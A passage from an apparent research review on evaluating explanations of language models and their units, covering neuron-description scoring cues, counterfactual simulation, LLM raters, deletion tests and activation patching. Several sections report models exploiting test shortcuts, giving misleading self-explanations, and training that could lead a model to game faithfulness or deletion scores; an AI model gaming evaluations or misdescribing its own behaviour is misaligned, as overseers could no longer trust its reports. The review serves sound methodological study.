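Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version the site had used. If the marks in non-activating passages had instead been placed at random, they would have hit the center about a fifth of the time, and the rule's balanced accuracy would have been .880. The rule would then not have been clearly better than the language models, as it would have beaten them on only 523 of the 1,001 runs. But a second rule uses only the number of marks, so it needs no assumption about where they were. Non-activating passages had 3.6 marks on average and activating ones had 1.9, and this rule reached a balanced accuracy of .969.

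Other versions of the software have similar problems. Neuronpedia's newer tests for a Gemma model use longer passages in which the strongest activation can be anywhere, so the center rule is nearly useless (.552). But counting the marks still scores .981, compared with .794 for the language models. EleutherAI's current software no longer centers passages by default, but it always marks the same position in non-activating passages, so a rule that checks this position scores .978.

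### Whether the scorers used the cue

The language models don't seem to have relied on the center mark. If they had, they would have scored close to .979. Chen also looked at the few passages where the mark was misleading. Each of three models accepted nine or ten of the 11 activating passages without a mark in the center, and rejected all five non-activating passages with one. So each model followed the cue on only one or two of these 16 passages, though that is a small sample.

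It is less clear whether the language models used the number of marks. They did somewhat better on features where the counting rule did well, with rank correlations of about .3, but this could also happen if the same features were easy to predict by either method.

Chen also compared the scores of one model, Jev, on cropped passages and on natural ones cut at random positions. Jev is a commercial model that gives probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Its average simulation score for 49 features was .478 on the cropped passages and .331 on the natural ones. The two kinds of passage also differed in length and in their mix of activating and random text, so cropping may not explain the whole drop. The features ranked in a fairly similar order on both kinds of passage, with a rank correlation of .732, and Chen did not find that the cue had changed the order.

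A model trained on such tests is more likely to learn the shortcut. Chen trained a small network to predict which tokens in Neuronpedia's passages activated a feature, and it scored .526 on features it had not seen. The same network trained without descriptions scored .438, or 83% as much. The network trained with descriptions scored only .193 on natural passages. A researcher who looked only at the .526 would greatly overestimate how much the network learned from descriptions.

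### Finding the passage or finding the word

The choice of passages can also give away answers in simulation tests. Neurons activate so rarely that a few random passages may contain no activity, so Bills and colleagues tested descriptions on a mixture of strongly activating and random passages. A simulator can then get a decent score by recognizing the strongly activating passages, even if it cannot identify which words activate the neuron.

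Chen separated these two abilities by splitting the correlation, *r*, into two parts:

*r* = *r*_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + *r*_b · η · η̂

The first part comes from differences within passages, and *r*_w is the correlation between tokens' real and predicted activations after subtracting the passage average from each. The second part comes from differences between passages, and *r*_b is the correlation between the passages' average real and average predicted activations. The share of the variation in real activations that lies between passages is η², and η̂² is the same share for the predictions.

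Suppose Dan wrote five of ten 20-word reviews, and the neuron activates only on the four-word sign-off in each of his. A simulator that predicts an activation of 1 on every word of Dan's reviews and 0 on every other word identifies the right reviews but not the sign-off. A ninth of the variation in real activations lies between reviews, so η is 1/3. The predictions vary only between reviews, so η̂ is 1 and the first part is zero. The score is 1/3, all of it from the second part.

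In a sample of 400 neurons from OpenAI's data, GPT-4's average simulation score was .160. Someone who knew each passage's true average activation but nothing about its words would have scored .288. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five strongest passages first, and a rule that predicts activity only on those five scores .227. GPT-4 did not see this order, so it could not have used the rule. Chen thought of the rule after looking at the data, so the comparison is somewhat generous to the rule. Still, a score of .160 on this test doesn't by itself show that a simulator can tell which words matter.

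Splitting the score can also change how we interpret a comparison between simulators. Jev averaged .197 on the same neurons, .037 more than GPT-4, but about .027 of that difference came from between passages and only .010 from within them. Jev's advantage over GPT-4 was therefore mainly in picking out the right passages. On the natural passages, however, .285 of its .331 score came from within passages, which is much better evidence that it could use a description to find the right words.

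### Two numbers to report beside a score

Chen recommends reporting every score beside the best score that a rule can get on the same test without using the description. Chen also recommends reporting the score after shuffling, when the scorer is given another unit's description. If the scorer does about as well with the wrong description, its score is weak evidence about the right one. Chen counts a score as evidence about a description only if it beats the best rule and shuffling lowers it to the rule's level or below.

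On the natural passages, Jev passed easily, scoring .331 with the right descriptions and .013 with shuffled ones. The best rule that predicted activity at the same position for every feature scored .015. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, also passed, scoring .194 with the right descriptions and .019 with shuffled ones. On OpenAI's neurons, Jev's score fell from .197 to .017 when Chen shuffled the descriptions, which shows that Jev was using them and that they weren't worthless. But the rule based on passage order scored .227, higher than Jev did with the right descriptions, so the size of Jev's score means little.

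A description can pass both checks and still be too broad. If a neuron activated only on corgis, the description "dog" would still predict its activations far better than an unrelated neuron's description would. Researchers could make the second check harder by swapping descriptions between similar neurons, such as one for corgis and one for poodles.

A high score also doesn't show that a unit reflects something the model has learned. Chen cites *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, in which Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2026) found that sparse autoencoders also get good scores on networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. Even a random network turns different words into different patterns of activity, so an autoencoder can presumably find a feature that activates on "Dan" and a language model can describe it correctly. The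 description would be accurate about when the feature activates, even though the network has no learned ability that the feature could help explain. Even in a trained network, a high score doesn't show that the unit affects the output.

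## Language models predicting another model's answers

Language models can also replace people in counterfactual simulation. One model, the target, answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the simulator, reads the question, answer and explanation, then predicts how the target will answer a changed version of the question. The researcher asks the target the changed question and checks the prediction against its answer. In most versions, the simulator also makes predictions without the explanation, and the score is how much the explanation improves its accuracy.

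### Pork in Casablanca

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to use counterfactual simulation on free-text explanations. In their example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, because bacon is pork and people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork for religious reasons. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that pork belly is not hard to find. The explanation was misleading, even though it was sensible and factually correct.

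Language models wrote ten changed questions for each explanation of a yes-or-no answer. Workers on Mechanical Turk then decided what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each one. About four in ten questions dropped out because the explanation implied nothing about them. Precision is the share of the rest on which the implied answer was the one the model gave:

precision = (implied answers that match the model's) / (questions with an implied answer)

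GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% when it reasoned before answering and 84% when it explained its answer afterwards. GPT-3.5 scored 77% both ways. These figures are hard to interpret because precision has no baseline. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so someone who knew the right answers but ignored the explanations might have predicted almost as well. But the measure can detect very bad explanations. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%.

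The researchers also checked whether the explanations people rated as more plausible were more precise, comparing four explanations for each question, two from each model. The average correlation between plausibility and precision was .012, while different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at .388. Plausibility ratings were therefore almost no help in identifying which explanations would lead readers to the right predictions.

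Chen and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they say that noise can't account for this result. With about six usable questions per explanation, chance alone would give precision a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, which could have hidden a weak relationship, though a strong one should still have been visible.

GPT-4 agreed with the workers about as well as they agreed with one another (kappas of .49 and .50), so the researchers used it in place of people for a second task. Later studies mostly use language models throughout.

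### Measuring the gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) added the missing baseline in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, none of which are still among the most capable models. The models answered questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to quit. Each question was paired with a changed version, which for most datasets was another real record that differed in one or two details, such as the patient's age. Five models acted as simulators, making predictions for 7,000 pairs of questions.

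The researchers divided the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Gemma 3 4B, the simulators were right 70.4% of the time without explanations and 81.2% with them. They gained 10.8 points out of a possible 29.6, for a normalized gain of 36.5%, the highest of the 18 models. The smallest Qwen model had the lowest normalized gain, 11.0%. Every model's explanations improved the simulators' accuracy overall.

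The average normalized gain from explanations was 42.8% on diabetes cases but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. On the dilemmas, explanations from every Gemma 3 model made predictions worse, with a normalized gain of −30.4% for the 12B model.

In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let the car go straight and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Many raters would presumably find the stated principle plausible, but it led the simulators to the wrong prediction.

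Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators predict wrongly after reading it. This happened with about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model. The term is a little too strong, because the count includes cases in which the simulators would have been wrong even without the explanation.

### Explanations from a different model

The researchers treat the gain as a measure of faithfulness. To test whether any reasonable explanation would produce the gain, they replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The second model had no access to the first model's internal workings.

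The replacement explanations worked nearly as well. For the GPT-5 models, the normalized gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. For Gemma 3, the figures were 35.0% and 33.2%. Across the five families, the replacements produced 88% to 95% of the original gain. The remaining difference was small but statistically significant, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. They may be right, but most of the gain doesn't depend on such knowledge.

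Explanations could transfer between models because different models weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways, so one model's explanation is often true of another. They could also help by correcting the simulators' tendency to predict too many changed answers. When the target's answer stayed the same, one simulator, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without an explanation and 18% with one.

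The two strongest simulators had less of this bias and gained only about 5 points from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. Their gain was still smaller after normalization, at just under a quarter compared with about a third for the others. A score therefore partly reflects how much help the simulator needs.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from a harder test, which used unusual behavior and mistakes on open-ended prompts rather than routine decisions about structured records. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of the five simulators, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves helped the weak simulators but hurt the strong ones, because the new explanations were specific and confident but often wrong. Explanations may therefore help least with unusual behavior, which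 is the behavior people most want explained.

### A fluent rewrite

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used the automated test to compare attributions put into words with explanations that models wrote themselves. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. An attribution method found the sentence and the word that most influenced each answer, and Hong and Roth inserted one or both into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the sentence …". They also had GPT-4o-mini turn the same material into one fluent sentence. GPT-5 mini, as the simulator, then predicted the target model's answer to another question about the same passage.

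The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers the simulator predicted exactly.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning before answering | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Template with sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Template with sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Model's explanation after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
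| Fluent rewrite | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Template with word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The fluent rewrite was much less useful than the clumsy template, although crowdworkers might well have preferred it. This is good evidence that polishing an explanation doesn't make it more useful for prediction, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of fluency, because the rewriting also removed information. In one example, the rewrite kept the quoted sentence's mention of an 1805 patent but left out its mention of an 1804 invention.

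The lost information may matter even if it reveals nothing about how the target works. The simulator's prompts, as Hong and Roth print them, don't include the passage, so a quoted sentence can help by supplying facts that answer the next question. Quoting a randomly chosen sentence improved predictions of Llama's answers by 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the influential one. The choice of sentence clearly mattered, but the influential sentence may also have been more relevant to the next question.

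The same problem affects the models' reasoning. In one case, the target wrote in its reasoning that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. When the next question asked when the Eastern office was founded, the simulator correctly predicted that the target would decline to answer. Anyone who had read the passage could have given the simulator that information. Llama's reasoning also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average, about three-quarters of the gain for Llama itself. The researchers conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task.

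Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen 3 models' raw reasoning was less useful than the explanations the models wrote for users. The reasoning was about five times as long, which could have made it harder to use. It also had fewer facts to add, because the simulator had already read the full description of each patient or employee.

The size of the gains also depended on the simulator. With DeepSeek-R1 in place of GPT-5 mini, the gain from quoting Llama's influential sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9. The model's reasoning still produced the largest gain, 17.9 points, and the fluent rewrite still added little, 0.6 points.

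### Simulators that solve the task themselves

Poché and colleagues used forward simulation to test whether simulators use explanations at all. The simulators predicted the outputs of classifiers that labeled texts by topic, sentiment, emotion or the profession of the person described. In the fullest version, a simulator received 20 texts with the classifier's labels and explanations, then predicted its labels for 20 new texts. Like Hase and Bansal, the researchers balanced the classifier's right and wrong answers, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score .5.

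Simulators given only a task description and the class names, without examples or explanations, often scored above .7. Matching all of the classifier's correct labels would earn only .5, so a simulator has to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes to reach .7. Presumably the same texts were hard for both the simulators and the classifiers.

Explanations made little difference. For three of the four simulators, explanations that described the classifier's main concepts usually added one to three points, and free-text explanations had no reliable effect. The fourth simulator, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly did worse with explanations.

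Very different explanations could get the same score. Two methods both scored .712 on a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method's main concept for dentists was words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", which counted against that label, while the other's was "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", which counted in its favor.

Simulators failed most clearly on film reviews. Given only the class names, they produced the true label more than 90% of the time but matched the classifier's answer only about half the time, because they were labeling the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. Telling them to reproduce that output, even when their own labels would differ, generally lowered their scores.

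A simulator that did this with Dan's review would predict a positive label from the word "wonderful" even after the researcher had deleted the sign-off. It would be wrong even if it had been given an explanation that correctly identified the sign-off, so the test would make a faithful explanation look useless.

A simulator can get credit for solving the task itself, which can inflate a raw score such as precision. Subtracting a baseline removes this credit, but the shortcut still tends to make the measured gain from an explanation too small. Explanations helped most in distinguishing similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators' own guesses were less reliable.

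### Explanations that leak the label

An earlier version of the test, ConSim, hid the class names. If "surgeon" becomes "Class_0", the simulator can't solve the task until it learns what Class_0 means. But hiding the names created another shortcut.

Poché and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a fake explanation method that gave the name of the class as its only concept. For a text in Class_0, the explanation was "surgeon". The simulator could learn from this what the hidden label meant, but not how the classifier recognizes surgeons. On average, the fake method scored .022 higher than the best real method and .138 higher than no explanation. When the class names were visible, it scored only .002 higher than no explanation.

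Subtracting a baseline doesn't solve this problem, because the leaked label appears only in the run with the explanation. Removing the class names from explanations wouldn't fully solve it either, since a word like "scalpel" would also reveal the answer.

The researchers recommend several controls:

- include extra inputs that the target gets wrong
- use new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't easily solve from its own knowledge
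- compare every method with one that only leaks the label
- use several simulators, preferably strong ones, and report their results separately
- repeat the test enough times for stable estimates, and report the size of each effect

Swapping in another model's explanation, as Mayne and colleagues did, is also a useful control when measuring faithfulness. The simulators in the study by Poché and colleagues had at most 15 billion parameters and did not use extended reasoning, so stronger models may make better use of explanations. Their study also used new texts rather than edited versions of a text the simulator had already seen.

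These controls matter more if developers train models on the test, as *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) proposes. The paper's simulator prompt includes a sensible warning that the target model sometimes makes mistakes, but the film-review results suggest that this may not be enough. A model trained for a high score could also learn to leak useful facts instead of describing its own behavior.

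### Asking a language model for a rating

Researchers can also ask a language model to rate an explanation from 1 to 5, as a crowdworker would. This is a different test, because nobody compares the rating with what the target does next. In ACORN, language models' ratings agreed with workers' ratings about as well as workers agreed with one another.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, collected both ratings and predictions. Their 38 human participants, mostly researchers and students, tried to tell two species of iris apart. They saw explanations from a classifier, in the form of LIME's feature weights or similar flowers, or no explanation. They also rated five statements about understanding, satisfaction, completeness, usefulness and trust. GPT-4o and a small Mistral model did the same tasks 38 times each.

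On every quality except understanding, the models' ratings of at least one kind of explanation differed significantly from people's. GPT-4o rated the LIME and similar-flower explanations significantly differently from each other on all five statements, while people did not on any. Yet GPT-4o identified the flowers about equally well with either explanation or with none, so its ratings did not reflect how much the explanations helped it. Wang and colleagues concluded that language models were not ready to replace human judges.

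The significance tests make the comparison look more precise than it is. Running one model 38 times produces very similar sets of ratings rather than 38 independent opinions, so even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Both models are also old.

Newer studies have mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), none of the three models' ratings correlated significantly with people's. The highest correlation was .50 (p = .10), so the study was too small to rule out moderate agreement. Two of the models' ratings of trustworthiness had a correlation of .86, but the third model's barely correlated with either. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) found much better agreement between models' ratings and those of 12 people who judged 24 explanations of software failures. Agreement was good on causes and suggested actions but lower on brevity.

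Like people, models can be too easily persuaded by plausible text. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept the answers to questions about images the same and changed only the explanations. Plausible explanations swayed the models' judgments of the answers, but the size of the effect varied by model and dataset.

The question a rater is asked matters as much as who the rater is. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) asked three language models to judge explanations of why a system had denied someone's request. Suppose a bank rejects a loan because the applicant's income is too low and their debt too high. An explanation that mentions only income gives a true reason, but raising their income alone would not get the loan approved.

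The models gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 for having correct reasons, but these ratings were poor at identifying which explanations would lead to approval. When one explanation would lead to approval and another wouldn't, the one that would got the higher rating only 56% to 62% of the time, counting ties as half. When the researchers instead asked whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved, the same figure was about 96% for one of the models.

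That model could evidently work out the outcome from the details of the case, but raters rarely have that kind of detail about how a classifier works.

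## Changing the input or the model to test an explanation

Researchers can also test an explanation without raters by changing the model's input or internal activity and comparing the result with what the explanation implies.

The simplest change is to delete words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer, defined two scores of this kind. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives its original answer when it reads the full text *x*, and let *r* be the highlighted words. Then

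comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness, because deleting it removes what the model relied on. Its sufficiency should be low, because the highlighted words should be enough to produce nearly the same output by themselves. (Some researchers reverse the second score so that higher is better.)

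Suppose the film-review classifier gives Dan's review a .90 probability of being positive. The probability is .88 without "wonderful" and .40 without the sign-off, so comprehensiveness is .02 for "wonderful" and .50 for the sign-off. If the classifier gives .42 to "wonderful" alone and .87 to the sign-off alone, their sufficiency scores are .48 and .03. The sign-off is the better explanation by both measures, although most people would have voted for "wonderful".

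DeYoung and colleagues also measured plausibility by scoring how much the models' highlights overlapped with human highlights. The human highlights were fairly reliable, with kappas of .62 to .85 on the six datasets where the researchers measured agreement.

### How people's highlights score

If plausible highlights were usually faithful, the words that people highlight should do well on deletion tests. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, checked this with four models on six datasets, including film reviews, fact-checking and personal attacks on Wikipedia. The most accurate model was RoBERTa, a language model now long out of date.

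Human highlights did "not necessarily" score well. For RoBERTa, average comprehensiveness on the six datasets was between .3 and .5. On five of the six, the highlights were also less sufficient for RoBERTa than for simpler models. But those comprehensiveness scores mean that removing the highlighted words lowered the probability RoBERTa gave its original prediction by an average of 30 to 50 percentage points, which is substantial. RoBERTa evidently relied on many of the same words as people, as one would expect of a model that had learned mostly sensible rules.

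A low score can have several causes. In one Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks, the annotator highlighted only one. Deleting that attack hardly affected the model's output (a comprehensiveness of .001) because the other attack was still there. In another case, the annotator highlighted nothing because the comment was harmless. The model predicted "no attack" even for an empty text, so the empty highlight counted as almost perfectly sufficient.

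Carton and colleagues therefore compared each score with the model's output on an empty text. If the film-review classifier gives an empty review a .35 probability of being positive, deleting the whole review lowers the probability by .55. The sign-off accounts for .50 of that drop, or 91%, and "wonderful" for 4%.

This adjustment doesn't penalize a highlight for being too long, so highlighting the entire review would get a perfect score on both tests. To detect padding, the researchers removed highlighted words at random, a few at a time, and measured how fast the scores changed. If a highlight stays sufficient after losing half its words, many of the highlighted words were irrelevant or redundant. Human highlights of film reviews showed this pattern, mostly because reviewers repeat the same opinion.

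The scores also kept changing during training after RoBERTa's accuracy had settled. This isn't necessarily a fault, since two equally accurate versions of a model may rely on different words. But it means a small difference between two explanation methods could disappear if someone trained the model slightly longer.

### What a deleted word leaves behind

A review with words missing may be unlike anything the model saw in training. The model's output may then change because the text is strange, not because the missing words mattered.

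Deletion can also make different texts identical. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, give the example of two sentences that differ only in the last word, "good" in one and "bad" in the other. The model labels the first positive and the second negative, and an explanation method highlights the last word of each. Without that word, the sentences are the same and must get the same label, so one of the two labels doesn't change and the test counts that explanation as a failure. The problem is smaller for comprehensiveness, which uses probabilities, because the model may become less sure of both answers.

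Ge and colleagues proposed looking for replacements that change the model's output instead. They tested this on logistic regression, a simple model whose weights provide a known explanation, and found that their scores matched that explanation better than deletion scores did.

A researcher who replaces part of an input has to choose what to replace it with. Changing "Five stars from Dan" to "Five stars from Ann" tests whether the name affects the classifier's output, while changing it to "One star from Dan" tests whether the rating does. A classifier might respond to one change and not the other, so a researcher who reports only that "the sign-off was replaced" has left out part of the result.

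A model can also get a high score without its explanations improving. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) detected when the input had words missing and changed the output accordingly. On one dataset, this raised comprehensiveness from .13 to .61 for highlights based on the model's attention, while accuracy on the task (an F1 score of 58.2) stayed the same. The same method raised the score for random highlights from .05 to .65. Few developers would do this on purpose, but training a model to score well on deletion tests could produce something similar by accident.

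Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, raise a different objection. Suppose a disease affects blood pressure, and blood pressure also rises with age, but the disease is equally common at every age. A good model will use a patient's age to correct the blood pressure reading. Deleting age changes the model's output, so the test identifies age as important, and a doctor may wrongly conclude that older people are at greater risk.

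The doctor is wrong about the disease, though. The explanation correctly shows that the model uses age, so it is faithful in the sense used here. An expert who knew that age had nothing to do with the disease would probably rate the explanation as implausible. Haufe and colleagues are right that someone who wants to learn about medicine needs more than faithfulness.

### Copying activity from one run to another

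Deleting words from the input can test an attribution, but a neuron description is about part of the model, so testing that part's role requires changing it. This is usually done with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses the prompts "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of" as an example. A researcher runs the model on both prompts, then reruns the Paris prompt with the activity at one word and one layer replaced by the activity from the Rome prompt. If the model now answers "Italy", the replaced activity carried information about which city the prompt named. The paper describes training language models to predict whether such a change will alter the output and, if so, what the new output will be. Researchers can check these explanations by running the experiment.

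Researchers also use patching to find out what restores a lost answer. Suppose the clean input is Dan's review, with a score of .90, and the corrupted input is the same review signed "Best wishes from Ann", with a score of .40. The researcher runs the classifier on the corrupted review but copies in one neuron's activity from the clean run. If the score rises to .75, the neuron's effect is

patched score − corrupted score = .75 − .40 = .35

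or 70% of the .50 that the new sign-off took away.

A small effect is harder to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the copied activity may not fit its new context, that several parts of a network may do the same job, and that a behavior may depend on a pattern spread across many units. It recommends combining patching with other tests, including a control in which the researcher copies unrelated activity. If the control also raised the score to .75, the result would be weak evidence about the neuron.

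Sparse autoencoder features have an additional problem, because an autoencoder never reproduces the model's activity exactly. If a researcher edits a feature and replaces the original activity with the autoencoder's version, the output may change because of errors in that version. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a solution, which is to add only the effect of the edit:

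*h*′ = *h* + *D*(*z*′ − *z*)

Here *h* is the original activity, *z* and *z*′ are the feature activations before and after the edit, and *D* converts features back into the model's activity.

The same survey cautions that a successful intervention supports a claim about the intervention's effect, and that explaining what the model does without the intervention requires more evidence. For example, raising a feature to ten times its usual strength might make the classifier label every review positive, even if the feature has no effect at its usual strength.

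### Whether a described neuron plays its part

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL both by observing the neurons and by changing their activity. The observational test used a sample of 300 neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least .8. On average, about a third of the text that fit a description did not activate the neuron (precision of .64), and about half of the text that activated the neuron did not fit its description (recall of .50). One neuron described as "days of the week" activated on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday.

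The second test measured whether neurons had the causal role that their descriptions implied. Suppose a group of neurons represents the concept of a year. The model completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If a researcher copies the neurons' activity from that run into a run on "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024. The score is the share of prompt pairs in which the model gives the predicted answer.

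The researchers applied this test to descriptions about numbers, verbs, times and places, which covered about 80,000 neurons, or 27% of the total. The tasks included converting miles to kilometers, putting verbs in the past tense and naming capitals. For each task, they selected neurons at random, by GPT-4's confidence in the relevant description, or by how closely the neurons' activity followed the concept in the test text.

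Although the descriptions look sensible, using them to choose which neurons to edit worked about as well as choosing at random. The one exception was numbers, where the descriptions helped, but much less than following the neurons' activity did.

Selecting neurons by how well their activity followed the concept had an advantage, because it used the test text itself. But its success shows that relevant neurons existed. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best followed the concept produced about 80% of the whole layer's effect. That 20% is still hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behavior as predicted. GPT-4's explanations may therefore have failed more because they treated neurons one at a time than because of their wording. The result also doesn't show how well descriptions of sparse autoencoder features would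 do.

Some of the descriptions were too vague to test properly. More than 30% in the full collection included the phrase "related to". One described a neuron as responding to "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which doesn't specify whether the neuron should activate on a question mark.

### Describing what a unit does

GPT-4 wrote those descriptions from text that activated the neurons, which doesn't necessarily indicate how the neurons affect the output. Oikarinen and colleagues' framework evaluates only descriptions of what activates a unit, which they consider perhaps its most significant limitation.

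*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual descriptions of a unit, which are based on text that activates it, with two alternatives. VocabProj uses the model's parameters to calculate which words the unit promotes, and TokenChange amplifies the unit and records which words become more likely. In both methods, a language model then writes a description from the list of words.

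The researchers tested whether a description fit a unit's effect on the output by having the model write short texts while they amplified that unit, then while they amplified each of two random units. A language model judged which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time. For one group of features in Gemma 2 2B, the judge was right 49% of the time with the usual descriptions, 57% with VocabProj and 55% with TokenChange.

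The usual method was better at describing what activates a unit. For neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, sentences written to fit its descriptions activated the neuron more than neutral sentences did in 86% of cases, compared with 71% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. Combining the sources of information generally worked best on both tests. For example, one feature activates on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Either fact alone would be misleading, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

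People could do the judge's task too. Matching a description to one of three sets of texts takes no knowledge of neural networks, and unlike a rating from 1 to 5, it has a right answer.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that features that closely track the input rarely have a strong, predictable effect on the output. One Gemma feature activated on forms of the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no clear effect, and amplifying it a lot made the model repeat "school". Another feature promoted the word "hair", although the words that activated it most were not about hair. Amplifying it by the right amount made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Features that track the input were more common in the early layers, and features that drive the output were more common in the later ones.

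Features chosen by their effect on the output were better at steering the model toward a topic. On a standard benchmark, Arad and colleagues report scores two to three times as high as earlier results for sparse autoencoders. Part of that gain came from other changes in their procedure, since their scores were higher than the earlier results even without this selection. Selecting features this way raised their scores from .293 to .546 in one layer and from .387 to .470 in another.

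Other evidence suggests that alignment with a model's activity is a poor predictor of causal effect. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), sets of features that aligned well with the model's activity had an above-median effect on its answer 54% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected if alignment and effect were unrelated.

An effect on one kind of text may not carry over to another. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an autoencoder trained on text in which profession and gender are strongly correlated. A feature that appears to represent profession in that text may do something different in text without the correlation.

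### Comparing plausibility with a patching score

Researchers have rarely measured plausibility and internal faithfulness on the same explanations. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) measured both by having six versions of Gemma 2 answer questions and then explain their answers. The versions came in three sizes, each with and without the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

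The faithfulness score compares what drove the answer with what drove the explanation. The researchers changed a few words in the question so that the right answer changed, then copied in activity from the original run, one word and one layer at a time. The resulting grid shows how much each place in the network helped restore the original answer. They made a second grid for the words of the explanation. The score is the cosine similarity between the two grids, which is 1 if the same places mattered in the same proportions and about 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

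GPT-4o judged each explanation's plausibility using six statements, such as whether the explanation was satisfying, complete and easy to understand. Plausibility and faithfulness were positively correlated on both datasets. Yeo and colleagues urge caution because of the small sample.

The sample was small because the comparison was between six models rather than hundreds of explanations. With six points, a correlation has to reach about .81 to be statistically significant. The larger models and the chatbots tended to do better on both measures, which could be because they were better at the task. On one dataset, which asked models to recognize statements that defy common sense, the correlation between the faithfulness score and the models' accuracy is about .85, based on the published figures.

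Individual explanations can show the opposite pattern. When asked what kind of parents make the happiest child, both versions of the largest model chose "loving couple". The version without chatbot training gave a clumsy explanation that ended with "loving couple best describes parents" and scored .70. Most people would presumably prefer the chatbot's explanation, that such a couple provides a "supportive and nurturing environment", but it scored .56.

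These results count against the claim that plausibility and faithfulness are unrelated. If better models give explanations that are both more plausible and more faithful, then the fact that one model's explanations are more plausible than another's is some evidence that they are also more faithful. But the results don't show that the more plausible of two explanations from the same model is more likely to be faithful. Chen, Zhong and colleagues found almost no relationship between plausibility and precision among explanations of the same questions.

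The faithfulness score can show that an answer and an explanation depend on the same parts of the input, but not that the explanation describes those parts correctly. For example, a language model might rely on Dan's sign-off to label a review positive, and the same sign-off might lead it to write an explanation full of words like "wonderful". The two grids could then look alike even though the explanation never mentions Dan.

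### Results that depend on the replacement

Yeo and colleagues replaced words instead of adding random noise to the model's representation of them. Adding noise is also a common way to corrupt an input, but it can disrupt the model. On the common-sense task, noise made a small Gemma model assign about the same probability to both possible answers. Replacing words reversed which answer was more probable, and researchers need that reversal to find where the model stores the relevant information.

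They also found that patching gave the changed words more importance than the rest of the statement in nearly 95% of cases, while SHAP often did not. The comparison itself favors patching, because when two inputs differ by only a few words, restoring the activity at those words tends to restore the answer. Patching was therefore likely to rank those words highly.

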